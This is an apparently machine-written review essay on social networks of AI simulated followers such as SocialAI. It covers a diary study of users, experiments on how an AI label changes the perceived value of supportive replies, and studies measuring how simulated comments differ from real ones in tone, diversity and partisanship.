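Then people began to see how the replies worked. On the second day, P8 thought they read as if the followers had been told which emotion to express. P2 switched to other follower types, hoping for something different, but got much the same replies and decided she had wasted her time that day. P4 scrolled to the end of the replies to his first post, watched more appear and found it "a bit unnerving". P18 could only skim them, and P16 lost patience because there were always more. By the fifth day, P8 felt sad to be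 talking to "an empty set of bots", and lonelier than if he had not used the app.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the early pleasure was fragile and short-lived. They did not publish daily counts, so this conclusion depends on their reading of the diaries and on a few dated entries. But several people had both favourable and unfavourable reactions. P2 felt less alone and then bored, and P20 felt famous and then no longer wanted to talk. The unfavourable mentions therefore can't all come from people who disliked the idea from the start.

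### Critics who agree

P20 lost interest because the followers only agreed with him, whereas people in a real group would have argued. PC Gamer's writer, who had chosen several types of follower, had the same complaint: "Even critics and cynics are yes men". This is a serious problem for Sayman's second aim because, if critics agree too, a user who chooses them to hear objections won't hear many.

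Yu and colleagues attribute the agreement to superficial role labels. Suppose a woman posts that she wants to leave her job and open a bakery. If the prompt describes a follower only as a pessimist, that label sets a tone but gives the model no reason to object to her plan. It might produce a gloomy joke about flour prices and then wish her luck. If the persona is instead a man who lost his savings on a café because he signed a long lease, he would probably ask about the rent. Yu and colleagues recommend followers with different values, beliefs and relationships to one another. Instruction tuning may add to the problem, since Park and colleagues suspected that it made the characters in their game town too agreeable.

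Not every reply was friendly. When Utterback announced his first post, a follower called Negative Ned dismissed it as "more noise in a sea of mediocrity". Utterback then posted that the government should regulate social media heavily, and next that it should not regulate it at all. Some replies cheered for free speech and others mocked it, which he considered a fair spread of ideas. But followers who always cheer or always sneer would produce a similar spread whichever opinion he posted. The app can clearly generate hostility, but it is harder to tell from these examples whether it generates reasoned disagreement.

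The explanation is also an inference, because Yu and colleagues did not report seeing the app's prompts or testing richer personas in it. The participants may also have had fewer hostile followers to choose from. If users still had to invite five people to unlock the trolls and haters during the study, most of these newcomers probably never had access to them.

### No conversation to overhear

On SocialAI the followers talk to the user but not to each other. P18 called this "a stark contrast to real life". P4 looked for a main feed of others' posts and found that nothing happened unless he started it. P10 usually reads social media without posting much, and the app gave him no way to do that. One public commenter had asked for followers who would start conversations among themselves, because "sometimes I just want to browse".

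Followers who ignore each other are less entertaining, and they can also contribute less. If one person says the bakery needs a cheaper site and another answers that a cheap site will have no passing trade, the owner learns something that neither remark contains alone. Without such replies, followers can only offer first reactions to the same post, which are likely to overlap. Yu and colleagues argue that groups make sense of things through this kind of friction, and that without it the platform becomes what users described as a "one-man show".

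The lack of conversation also helps explain the sense of obligation. Members of a group chat can ignore most messages because they are meant for someone else, but on SocialAI every message is for the user. P20 found that answering one reply set off several more, in an endless cycle. Followers also returned to old subjects. P6 wrote that they kept asking whether she had found inspiration or tried one thing or another, "and I hate that". P7 had earlier found the followers' advice on exercise helpful, but she had no idea what to say when they brought up conversations from the first day. Late replies made P4 feel noticed, but similar ones made P6 and P7 feel pursued. The simulated fans at the concert were less demanding, because they mostly shouted at the stage and nobody had to answer them.

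P6 felt the pressure even though she knew the followers were AI. Yu and colleagues relate such reactions to a 1990s theory called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people apply social habits such as politeness to machines without thinking. That may be right, but the study itself could have produced some of the pressure. The researchers had asked P6 to use the app every day, and she felt she had to think of something worth posting. Someone who had downloaded SocialAI out of curiosity could have closed it. The theme also has only seven mentions.

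Another seven mentions were about the simulated followers' situation. P4 felt bad that replies "kept endlessly generating for my amusement", and P20 was uncomfortable that the followers had to respond to him and could not form relationships of their own. PC Gamer's writer felt like "an omnipotent god over a kingdom I loathe". These people valued attention less when followers could not withhold it, and were slightly embarrassed to receive it.

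Yu and colleagues suggest letting users limit how many followers respond, spacing out the replies and adding a setting for less attention. These changes would probably reduce the overload, but people felt popular because dozens of replies arrived at once. A user who receives three replies over an afternoon may find them easier to answer but is unlikely to feel like a celebrity.

### Comforted or lonelier

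The favourable reports matter too. Some public commenters used the app to rehearse. One put draft tweets into it to see how the followers would react, and another said it had improved an idea and prepared them for the real world. Another commenter, who felt lonely on ordinary social networks because nobody responded, found the simulated followers "pretty real". In the diaries, P5 complained about exam stress and found the positive replies encouraging. P1 received a restaurant recommendation and planned to look into it. P10, who was thinking about careers, realised from the replies that he had not considered job satisfaction.

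The comfort seems to have been slight, though. P5 also wrote that the positive mood helped with stress "not much and almost unnoticeable". P18 wanted emotional support when he wrote about the difficulties of applying for a PhD, but he received "grand theories". When PC Gamer's writer told the followers about feeling depressed, one suggested getting a cup of coffee together. The writer reflected that an isolated person might have benefited from coffee with a friend, which the simulated follower could not offer. The reply is worrying because the app's maker recommends the app for therapy.

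Some users also came away more motivated to socialise with real people, according to Yu and colleagues. If this were common, it would be the most important benefit, because it is the opposite of the isolation that a few public commenters feared. But Yu and colleagues do not say how many people reported it or quote any of them. The reason is also unclear. Practice with simulated followers might make someone more confident about talking to people, or the followers might be so unsatisfying that the person misses human company. In the second case, wanting to see friends could be the same reaction as feeling lonelier, which P8 reported. A reply to TechRadar's reviewer from Elena Bookworm, one of SocialAI's simulated followers, suggested that discussing the posts with humans might be better.

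### After the first week

The diary study covers one app and one week, with 20 recruited people and no control group. Nobody measured loneliness before and after, so P8's remark that he felt lonelier relies on his own sense of how he would have felt without the app. People who seek out such an app may also respond differently from people who agree to try it for a gift card. SocialAI averaged 4.2 out of 5 across 353 App Store ratings, which is higher than the diaries would suggest, but those ratings come from people who chose to install the app, and people who lost interest may not have left one.

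Sayman's comparison with a diary suggests a suitable control. Some people could write private posts that nobody answers, others the same kind of posts to a single chatbot, and others could use SocialAI. If all three groups felt equally relieved, the benefit would come from writing and not from the followers. The participants in this study were already keeping a diary for the researchers, which may itself have helped some of them.

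There seems to be no such experiment from 2025 or 2026 on a social network of simulated followers, and no study from those years that followed its users for longer than a week. Yu and colleagues call for longer studies. They cite an experiment by Geng and others in which people managing premenstrual syndrome engaged more deeply with a group of chatbots than with one, but that system had a specific health purpose and the finding is about engagement, not loneliness.

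Research on one-to-one chatbots has gone further, with discouraging results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers did not assign anyone a companion, so people whose friendships were already weakening may have been more likely to keep using the service. Nearly two-thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey, so those who remained may not be typical either. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found the effects in its title among people who stopped using ChatGPT.

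These studies can't establish how a crowd of simulated followers affects someone, because a single companion doesn't produce the flood of replies or the feeling of fame. Researchers could adapt the design of *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which compared Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who never posted about AI assistants. But finding enough SocialAI users might be difficult, because perhaps 1,600 people use it each month.

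A longer study could also catch changes that the diaries missed. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already had AI companions tried an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, the way they saw it had moved significantly closer to the way they saw their own companions. Unlike most newcomers to SocialAI, these people were used to such relationships, but first impressions of a simulated companion can evidently keep changing well after the seventh day.

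## Does support count for less when people know a machine wrote it?

SocialAI's users knew that no person had read their posts, and many of them also complained that the replies were all alike. Either could explain why the pleasure wore off. The diaries can't separate the two, because a model wrote every reply and every user knew it. Psychologists have separated them by sometimes lying to people about who wrote a message.

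### The words and the label

Suppose a man posts that he has failed his driving test for the third time. A researcher collects one reply from a person and one from a language model. For each reply, she tells some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, then asks them to rate how heard it would make them feel, from 1 to 7. The average ratings might look like this (the figures are invented).

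| | Readers told that a person wrote it | Readers told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| A model wrote it | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Each column holds the label constant, so the 0.6 rise within it is the effect of having the model write the reply. Each row holds the words constant, so the 0.6 fall across it is the effect of labelling the reply as the model's. If the researcher had labelled every reply truthfully, she would have only the two scores of 5.0 and might conclude that it makes no difference who replies. She would miss that the model wrote the better reply and that the label cancelled its advantage.

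In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which had replied. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that when the labels in this study were truthful, people felt equally heard by both.

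Other researchers have since found both effects many times. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review this work in *AI-Generated Empathy* and call the effects "two dueling effects". The advantage of the model's words is very consistent, but the size of the label effect varies a good deal.

### How much the label takes away

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) showed 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. Readers found the same advice less empathic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, by about a quarter of the typical spread between readers' ratings. Advice labelled as coming from both did no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. Readers also thought the AI-labelled advice was less reliable, but they found it just as easy to understand.

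*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. A model wrote the replies, and the researchers varied only whether they were labelled as written by a person or by AI. People found the replies more empathic when they thought a person had written them. The AI label mainly reduced their sense that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them.

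Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found smaller differences. They used short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, 50 by people and 50 by GPT-4, and chose the ones earlier readers had considered most human. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces from 1 to 5. Those who saw a label gave these average scores:

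| Rating | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | Model text, human label | Model text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Writer recognises feelings | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Writer shares feelings | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Writer wants to engage | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

The model's advice did significantly better on every measure except sharing feelings. No overall effect of the label passed the researchers' strict threshold for significance, and they describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited. But advice labeled as AI scored lower in all eight comparisons. Many readers also paid little attention to the label, and the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants who could not recall their instructions.

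In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, next to a small picture of a person or a robot. This time, 500 people gave advice labelled as AI significantly lower scores for quality (3.60 against 3.91) and for sharing feelings (3.08 against 3.41). The text itself still affected quality scores more than the label did. The model's text scored 0.59 higher than human text, while advice labelled as AI scored 0.31 lower than advice labelled as human.

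Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice about an imagined break-up, whereas Yin and colleagues' participants read replies about their own lives. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people who really need empathy may react differently, so their results are a better guide to how an onlooker judges a supportive comment than to how it feels to receive one.

### Why the model's words do well

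Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, tested supportive replies without telling readers who had written them. They asked 431 people to imagine that a stranger had insulted them on social media ("You are an idiot") or wished them dead. Each person then read three replies, one from GPT-4o, one from a mental health professional and one from a lay person. On a seven-point scale, people felt more heard after reading GPT-4o's replies (5.43) than after reading those of the professionals (4.15) or the lay people (4.39). GPT-4o's replies also made them feel better able to cope, and results were similar among the 239 who had experienced online harassment.

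The professionals' low score does not measure how well therapy works, because each had typed short answers to three unrelated comments without knowing the patient or being able to ask a question. The models also suggested more ways of coping, averaging 5.6 per reply compared with 1.3 for the human writers in the wider set of replies from which Bergner and colleagues drew these. One reply from GPT-4o included a polite answer to send to the person who had left the insult.

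Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked for what such responses have in common. They collected replies to people seeking support on Reddit and broke them down into ten tactics, including paraphrasing the problem (P), validating the person's feelings (V), giving advice (A) and giving information (I). They wrote each reply as a string of letters, so one that restates the problem, calls the feelings understandable and suggests a solution is PVA. The researchers then searched for a pattern that fit as many of the models' strings as possible.

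They found one. A typical reply may open with sympathy. It then paraphrases what the person said and validates their feelings, in either order. It goes on to give advice and information tied to the person's situation, with reassurance along the way. The man who failed his driving test might read, "I'm so sorry to hear that. Failing a third time must be crushing, and anyone would feel discouraged. It could help to practise on the test routes."

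The pattern fitted 83 to 90% of replies from three models, and 60 to 83% of replies from three newer models that were not used to find it. It fitted only 40% of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology, and 6% of popular Reddit comments. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because Gueorguieva and colleagues designed the pattern to fit them, and a different one might fit human writers better. But none of the models' replies in the first study mentioned an experience of the writer's own, while 17% of the human replies did. Among the Reddit comments, 68% did.

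### When fifty replies arrive

Suppose that fifty simulated followers reply to the man's post. If they write like the newer models, between 30 and 41 of them will follow the same plan, compared with between 3 and 20 of fifty human replies. The first simulated reply may well comfort him, but by the tenth he will have read repeatedly that he failed his test and that anyone would feel discouraged.

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to miss the pattern until they have had several interactions. An experiment in which each reader sees one reply, or five replies by different writers, will therefore miss most of the problem. We can't infer the value of the fiftieth reply from the high score for a single one. Once the man notices the pattern, he also has good reason to suspect that one program wrote everything, so repetition could have the effect of an AI label even without one.

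Personas might break the pattern, but Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In their study, 492 students each spent about 15 minutes taking turns with a partner to answer increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers came from either real students or a model answering as six students it had invented. The invented students revealed more about themselves than the real ones did. When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones after emotional conversations.

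When their partner was labeled as an AI, participants still came to feel closer to it, but the effect was weaker and they wrote shorter answers. A persona can therefore supply the personal stories that ordinary model replies lack. But when a follower says "I failed four times myself," it is comforting partly because it really happened, and a reader who sees the AI label knows it didn't.

### Choosing a person anyway

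People do not always choose the source whose replies they rate more highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) offered participants two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In each round, participants imagined a painful event, such as a father's death, chose a deck, then read and rated a reply that actually came from that source.

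| Study | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined events, online participants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2: imagined events, students | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3: imagined events, best human replies | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4: participants' own experiences | 58% | 0.26 |

The figure for the first study combines empathy with related ratings, such as comfort. In the first three studies people had 16 or 20 turns, so they made most of their choices after seeing replies from at least one deck. They still chose the human deck more often, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. The preference was mild, though, and in the first and last studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

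The third study used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. The AI's lead almost disappeared, and people chose the human deck most often. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies, so much of the AI's advantage there may be an advantage over them in particular. Wenger and colleagues also found that AI replies did not reliably beat good human replies on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

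The same participants provide a limited test of repetition. In the second study they read about eight AI replies each, on average, and their ratings stayed high overall. But each reply concerned a different event, so nobody read several versions of the same consolation.

### A prejudice, or the price of attention?

On one reading, the label effect is a bias. People expect AI to be cold, so they mark down a good reply when they learn that AI wrote it, and they will stop as they get used to good replies. Wakslak allowed for this when she said that the effects may change over time, in comments reported by Labroots (2024).

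On the other reading, people are right to discount the reply. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that an AI gives up nothing by responding, so its response does not show that the recipient matters to anyone. Suppose that people who care about you reply to nine in ten of your sad posts, and people who don't care reply to one in ten. A reply from an acquaintance then multiplies the odds that this person cares about you by nine. A simulated follower replies to every post by every user, so the odds that anyone cares stay the same whether you get one such reply or fifty.

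How strongly a reply indicates interest depends on who stays silent, and the time it takes to reply matters because it keeps indifferent people from replying. A developer could program simulated followers to ignore nine posts in ten. A reply might then indicate that the post was interesting, but nobody would have spent time writing it.

If the effect is a bias, it should shrink with experience and also appear in judgements unrelated to caring. If attention is valuable because a person gives something up to provide it, the effect should persist with experience and be strongest when people judge the writer's feelings and motives. In that case, a human message should also lose value if the writer had a machine's help.

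Several results favour the second reading. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they rated it. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than receive a chatbot's at once. They were probably not waiting for the words alone, since the chatbot's are usually better. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, one of the two significant label effects was on whether the writer seemed to share the reader's feelings.

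But the fall in perceived reliability that Reis and colleagues found looks more like a bias, since medical advice can be correct however little effort went into it. Wenger and colleagues' results on effort also pose a problem for Perry's argument. People rated replies more highly when they thought the responder had put in more effort, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But in all four studies they judged that the AI had put in more effort than the human. Perhaps they were answering as if the AI were a person, as Wenger and colleagues suggest, or judging effort from the finished text. Either way, people don't seem to keep in mind as they read that the AI's reply took no effort.

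Nobody has shown that the effect is fading. Festor and colleagues suggest familiarity as one reason why their differences were small, but they finished collecting data before Rubin and colleagues' paper came out, so we can't infer a trend from the order of publication. People with a more favourable attitude to AI rated the advice higher in general, which doesn't show that the label mattered less to them. A proper test would repeat the same experiment every year, or follow new users for months.

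The AI label can also help. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine arriving late for work and listen to a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about the incident, and then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who thought it came from a co-worker (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5). They were also less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). A second experiment gave similar results when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline. Neither experiment included a group that received no support, so we can't tell whether the AI calmed people or the thought of a human listener made them more anxious.

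Raveendhran and Foulk explain the result by saying that people expect little of AI and do not expect it to judge them. This fits with some of the concert viewers and one of the programming students saying that simulated company was less stressful. It also fits Perry's argument, because a listener who is unable to think badly of someone is also unable to think well of them. The relief and the lack of recognition may therefore have the same cause. Raveendhran and Foulk ran both experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If people come to believe that AI has feelings and opinions about them, they may value its praise more and also fear its judgement.

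People can find a reply useful without believing that anyone cares. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom thought that AI empathy lacks real caring and shared feeling. They still told chatbots very sensitive things, because the chatbots seemed to understand their situation and gave helpful answers. So even if the label effect disappeared from ratings, Perry could reply that people had got used to doing without real caring, and researchers could not prove her wrong with a questionnaire about feeling heard.

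Participants in these experiments usually received one reply to each message, or a few that they judged separately, whereas a simulated audience might send dozens at once. None of the experiments tested the effect of a crowd. To test this, researchers could show people either one reply or fifty, labelled as coming from either humans or an AI. If Perry is right, fifty replies should mean far more to someone than one when they are labelled human, but hardly more when they are labelled AI.

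## How closely do simulated comments resemble real ones?

The experiments on supportive replies measured how a message made its reader feel, not how closely it resembled real comments. Researchers have measured that resemblance by comparing simulated comments with real ones from Reddit, X, YouTube and Spanish news outlets. Large sets of simulated comments differ from real sets in tone, variety and meaning.

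### Judges, counts and distances

The simplest test is to ask people which comments are real. For *ThreadBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied SocialAI) showed 436 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated from the same post. Participants chose the one they thought was real or said they couldn't tell. When the generator was OASIS, an existing program for simulating social media, the majority vote failed to identify the real discussion in 61% of pairs.

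Researchers can also measure a trait across many comments. Yu and colleagues measured twelve traits of each discussion, including politeness, disagreement, personal stories and variation in length. For each of eight subjects, they compared 150 generated discussions with 150 real ones, and a trait passed if two statistical tests found no significant difference. When they compared two sets of real discussions, traits passed about 94% of the time. Discussions generated by OASIS passed on at most two of the twelve traits, and often on none.

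An example about trouble signing in to a streaming app shows how a simulation can do well with judges but badly on counts, such as how many comments are replies. In the simulated discussion, one user after another agreed that the app was "being weird again", in comments of similar length. Any of these comments could have come from a person. In the real discussion, one user described a workaround, another complained that casting from a phone lowered the picture quality, and a third told people to buy their own subscription. Across the benchmark, 46% of real comments replied to another comment, while none of OASIS's did. Someone judging a pair of discussions tends to look for a sentence that no human would write, and a simulated discussion may not contain one even if its comments are dull and all agree.

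Researchers can compare the meanings of comments with an embedding model, which turns each comment into a vector, a long list of numbers. Comments with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two comments is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

In one example from *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), a real user responded to a post about Skittles with "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why. Pathetic". One simulated reply, "Now I know why I never liked them", was at a distance of 0.08 from the real comment, and another, which called the poster a loser, was at 0.27. A single distance is a crude measure, though. When a real user wrote "I'm so sorry for your loss", a simulated reply that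 began "Sorry to hear that about your dad" was at 0.29, further away than the insult was from the Skittles comment. Averages over many comments are more reliable, and researchers can also check whether real and simulated comments occupy the same regions.

Software can detect simulated comments better than people can. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models, which anyone can download, reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users. They then trained a classifier, a program that in this case told these replies from human ones. It was right at least 85% of the time at first, compared with 50% for guessing, and 70 to 80% of the time after the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more human. A reply's hostility was one of the most useful clues.

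### Replies to Spanish news

Comparing rare traits such as hate speech requires a large sample. Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, used reactions to five Spanish news outlets, posted in January 2021 on the outlets' websites or on X. They matched 5,631 news items with 58,555 real replies and had each of five models write as many replies to each item as real people had.

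The researchers described an invented user in each prompt, giving a name, gender, age, occupation, education, personality and interests. They requested a short reply in Spanish and allowed for human bias. Some models tended to refuse to comment on sensitive news, so the researchers used versions less likely to refuse where necessary. All five models were open and much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

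The researchers then repeated the experiment after behavioural fine-tuning, which means training a model further on records of what real audiences did. They used 16,567 Spanish posts and replies from the social network Bluesky and the same news collection, leaving out the items used in the test. The table gives percentages before and after this training. Its last column shows the total variation distance, which, as in the bicycle video example, is the smallest number of replies in 100 that would have to change tone to match the real public.

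| Source | Hateful | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Wrong tone, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real replies | 4.03 | 62.6 | 28.6 | 8.7 | – |
| Llama 8B | 0.002 → 0.010 | 66.7 → 71.1 | 8.9 → 9.1 | 24.4 → 19.8 | 20 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 → 5.50 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 18.4 → 33.1 | 39.8 → 9.4 | 31 → 5 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.010 → 0.041 | 70.8 → 73.0 | 10.6 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 17.0 | 18 → 19 |
| Qwen3 | 0.002 → 2.59 | 27.9 → 63.5 | 8.7 → 20.2 | 63.5 → 16.3 | 55 → 8 |
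| GPT-OSS | 0 → 0.015 | 2.8 → 79.6 | 4.1 → 13.7 | 93.1 → 6.7 | 84 → 17 |

Before fine-tuning, the five models wrote 292,775 replies, and a hate-speech detector flagged eight. At the 4% rate of real replies, it would have flagged almost 12,000. A judge reading a handful of replies could easily miss this difference, because a random set of ten real replies contains no hate speech about two-thirds of the time.

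The mood of the simulated comments also varied by model. GPT-OSS portrayed readers as delighted by nearly everything, while Mistral 24B overstated their anger. All five models produced too few neutral replies.

Fine-tuning brought the tone of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 close to that of real readers but barely changed Llama or the larger Mistral. Mistral 7B then wrote too many hateful comments, perhaps because 977 of the 16,567 training examples were hateful. Its rate of 5.5% was close to the 5.9% in the training data, though three other models were trained on the same examples and still wrote almost no hateful comments.

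To compare meanings, Buitrago López and colleagues used MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how much two collections of vectors overlap. No model scored above 0.014 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Mistral 7B reached 0.18 and Qwen3 reached 0.14, much higher but still low. The others stayed near 0.01. GPT-OSS also became very repetitive, with the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in its replies falling from 0.81 to 0.19, even as its tone moved closer to the public's.

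The hate rates for simulated replies are approximate because the detector labelled them, whereas people labelled the real replies. When run on the real replies, the detector found only 46% of the hateful ones. It also wrongly flagged some others, so its total came to about three-quarters of the true number. If it undercounts simulated hate by as much, the true rate after fine-tuning is about 3.4% for Qwen3 and 7.2% for Mistral 7B, which would put Qwen3 closer to the real rate and Mistral 7B further from it. Eight hateful replies in 292,775 would still be far too few after any plausible correction.

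The real percentages also come from 337,807 replies in the wider collection, not just the 58,555 matched ones. All the replies date from one month nearly six years ago. The simulated users had invented profiles, so some of the mismatch may come from simulating people unlike those who actually replied.

### Standing in for a particular commenter

Giving the model a real person's record removes that last problem. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) studied two Reddit communities from the 2016 US presidential election, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They removed about 10,700 comments by 487 users, one at a time, and had GPT-4 write each replacement as the same user, based on the thread so far and that user's comments from 2015.

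The researchers found it hard to tell generated comments from real ones in random samples, though they did not run a formal test with judges. They also converted the comments into vectors of 1,536 numbers and flattened these into a two-dimensional map, where real and generated comments formed clearly separate clusters. Flattening can exaggerate gaps, but the gap also appeared in the original vectors. The researchers set GPT-4's temperature to 0, which gives the least variety and may have tightened its clusters.

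The simulated comments largely lacked disagreement. In the Clinton community 11% of the users' histories opposed the candidate, and in the Trump community 22% did, but almost none of the comments that GPT-4 wrote from these histories expressed opposition. When the researchers gave GPT-4 an invented history of fierce opposition, fewer than 30% of the resulting comments opposed the candidate, whereas an invented history of support produced supportive comments more than half the time. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so its mistakes may have affected these figures.

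Schwager and colleagues measured how much different kinds of information about a user help a model predict that user's next reply. They used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some prompts included up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, along with the posts they answered. Others included a biography that a larger model had written from those replies. For 650 English-speaking users of X, the average distances between Llama's predictions and the real replies were as follows.

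| Information about the user | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, giving the model a user's earlier replies helped much more than giving it a biography. With only a biography, it wrote replies almost five times as long as the real ones, because a description of a person doesn't show how short a reply on X should be. The model learned this from fine-tuning on other users' replies. A fine-tuned model given no information about the user did as well as an untuned one given a biography and earlier replies. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people on X generally reply, and information about the individual added little. To judge whether 0.40 is close, we would need to know how far apart two real people's replies to the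 same post usually are.

### Why the crowd comes out wrong

Companies train their models to be helpful and inoffensive, and this probably explains most of the missing hostility. Pagan and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning were harder to detect than instruction-tuned versions. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rarely dissents because its developers designed it as an assistant. They found that at most about 1% of its comments were violent.

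In the Spanish study, though, Llama and Mistral 24B were more negative than real readers before fine-tuning, so politeness doesn't explain every difference. The shortage of neutral replies may partly come from the prompt, which listed "enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt, or surprise" as reactions the models could express. Many real replies express no strong emotion, and many others are angry.

Another cause is that one model usually writes for everyone. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, define the diversity of a set of comments as the average dissimilarity between two of them picked at random. Suppose that two comments from the same model have a dissimilarity of 0.4 on average, and two from different models 0.5 (the figures are invented). If *K* models write equal shares, two random comments come from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so the diversity of the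 mixture is

0.4 × 1/*K* + 0.5 × (1 − 1/*K*).

One model gives 0.40, two give 0.45, five give 0.48 and fifteen give 0.49. Most of the gain comes from the first few models, and adding models helps only if they really differ from one another.

Tripto and colleagues found this pattern when they compared comments from 35 models from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with more than a million human comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. Comments from a single model varied the least. Making the model's word choices more random added little variety, but using up to about fifteen models per video added more, especially when they came from different companies. Human comments were still the most diverse overall. Mixed models could match or exceed human variety in small sets, but their variety fell faster as the sets grew. This is another reason a reader who sees ten comments may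 notice nothing wrong. The comparison also favored the models, because the researchers had removed toxic human comments.

Personas are meant to supply the missing variety, but they can also introduce stereotypes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with different amounts of detail. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. Models added facts such as income and occupation, then political views and hobbies, and wrote a free-form description for the most detailed version. Models then answered survey questions as these people.

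In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. As models wrote more of each persona, the vote shifted towards the Democrats, until the personas with free-form descriptions gave them every state. These personas also tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one. Their descriptions often used words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead. These were multiple-choice answers, not comments, but a simulated viewer with a model-written biography would have the same kind of rosy background.

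Prompting a model with real users' histories avoids invented biographies but doesn't prevent exaggeration. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 election on X. Some prompts gave only a user's political leaning, and others gave the username, profile text and 30 past posts. When the model DeepSeek wrote replies for Republican users, about 45% favoured the Republicans with the leaning alone, compared with 95% with the history. For politically neutral users, adding the history cut the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%.

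Giving the models users' post histories also increased surface marks of partisanship. Real users put emojis in about 13% of their posts and hashtags in about 4%, whereas over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. About 5% of real replies were toxic, and the share was higher for Google's models when they had the histories. The effect varied, and the larger Gemini model reproduced users' politics fairly well. The histories contained only posts about the election, so they made people look more political than they probably were, as Nudo and colleagues partly acknowledge.

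A history can both improve predictions, as it did in one study, and produce caricatures, as it did in another. Suppose a man writes about politics in six of every ten replies, and nobody can tell in advance which six. A model that always writes about politics will be right about whether a reply is political 60% of the time. A model that writes about politics in a random 60% of its replies will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always repeating someone's most common behaviour therefore predicts individual replies better, but represents the full set of replies less accurately.

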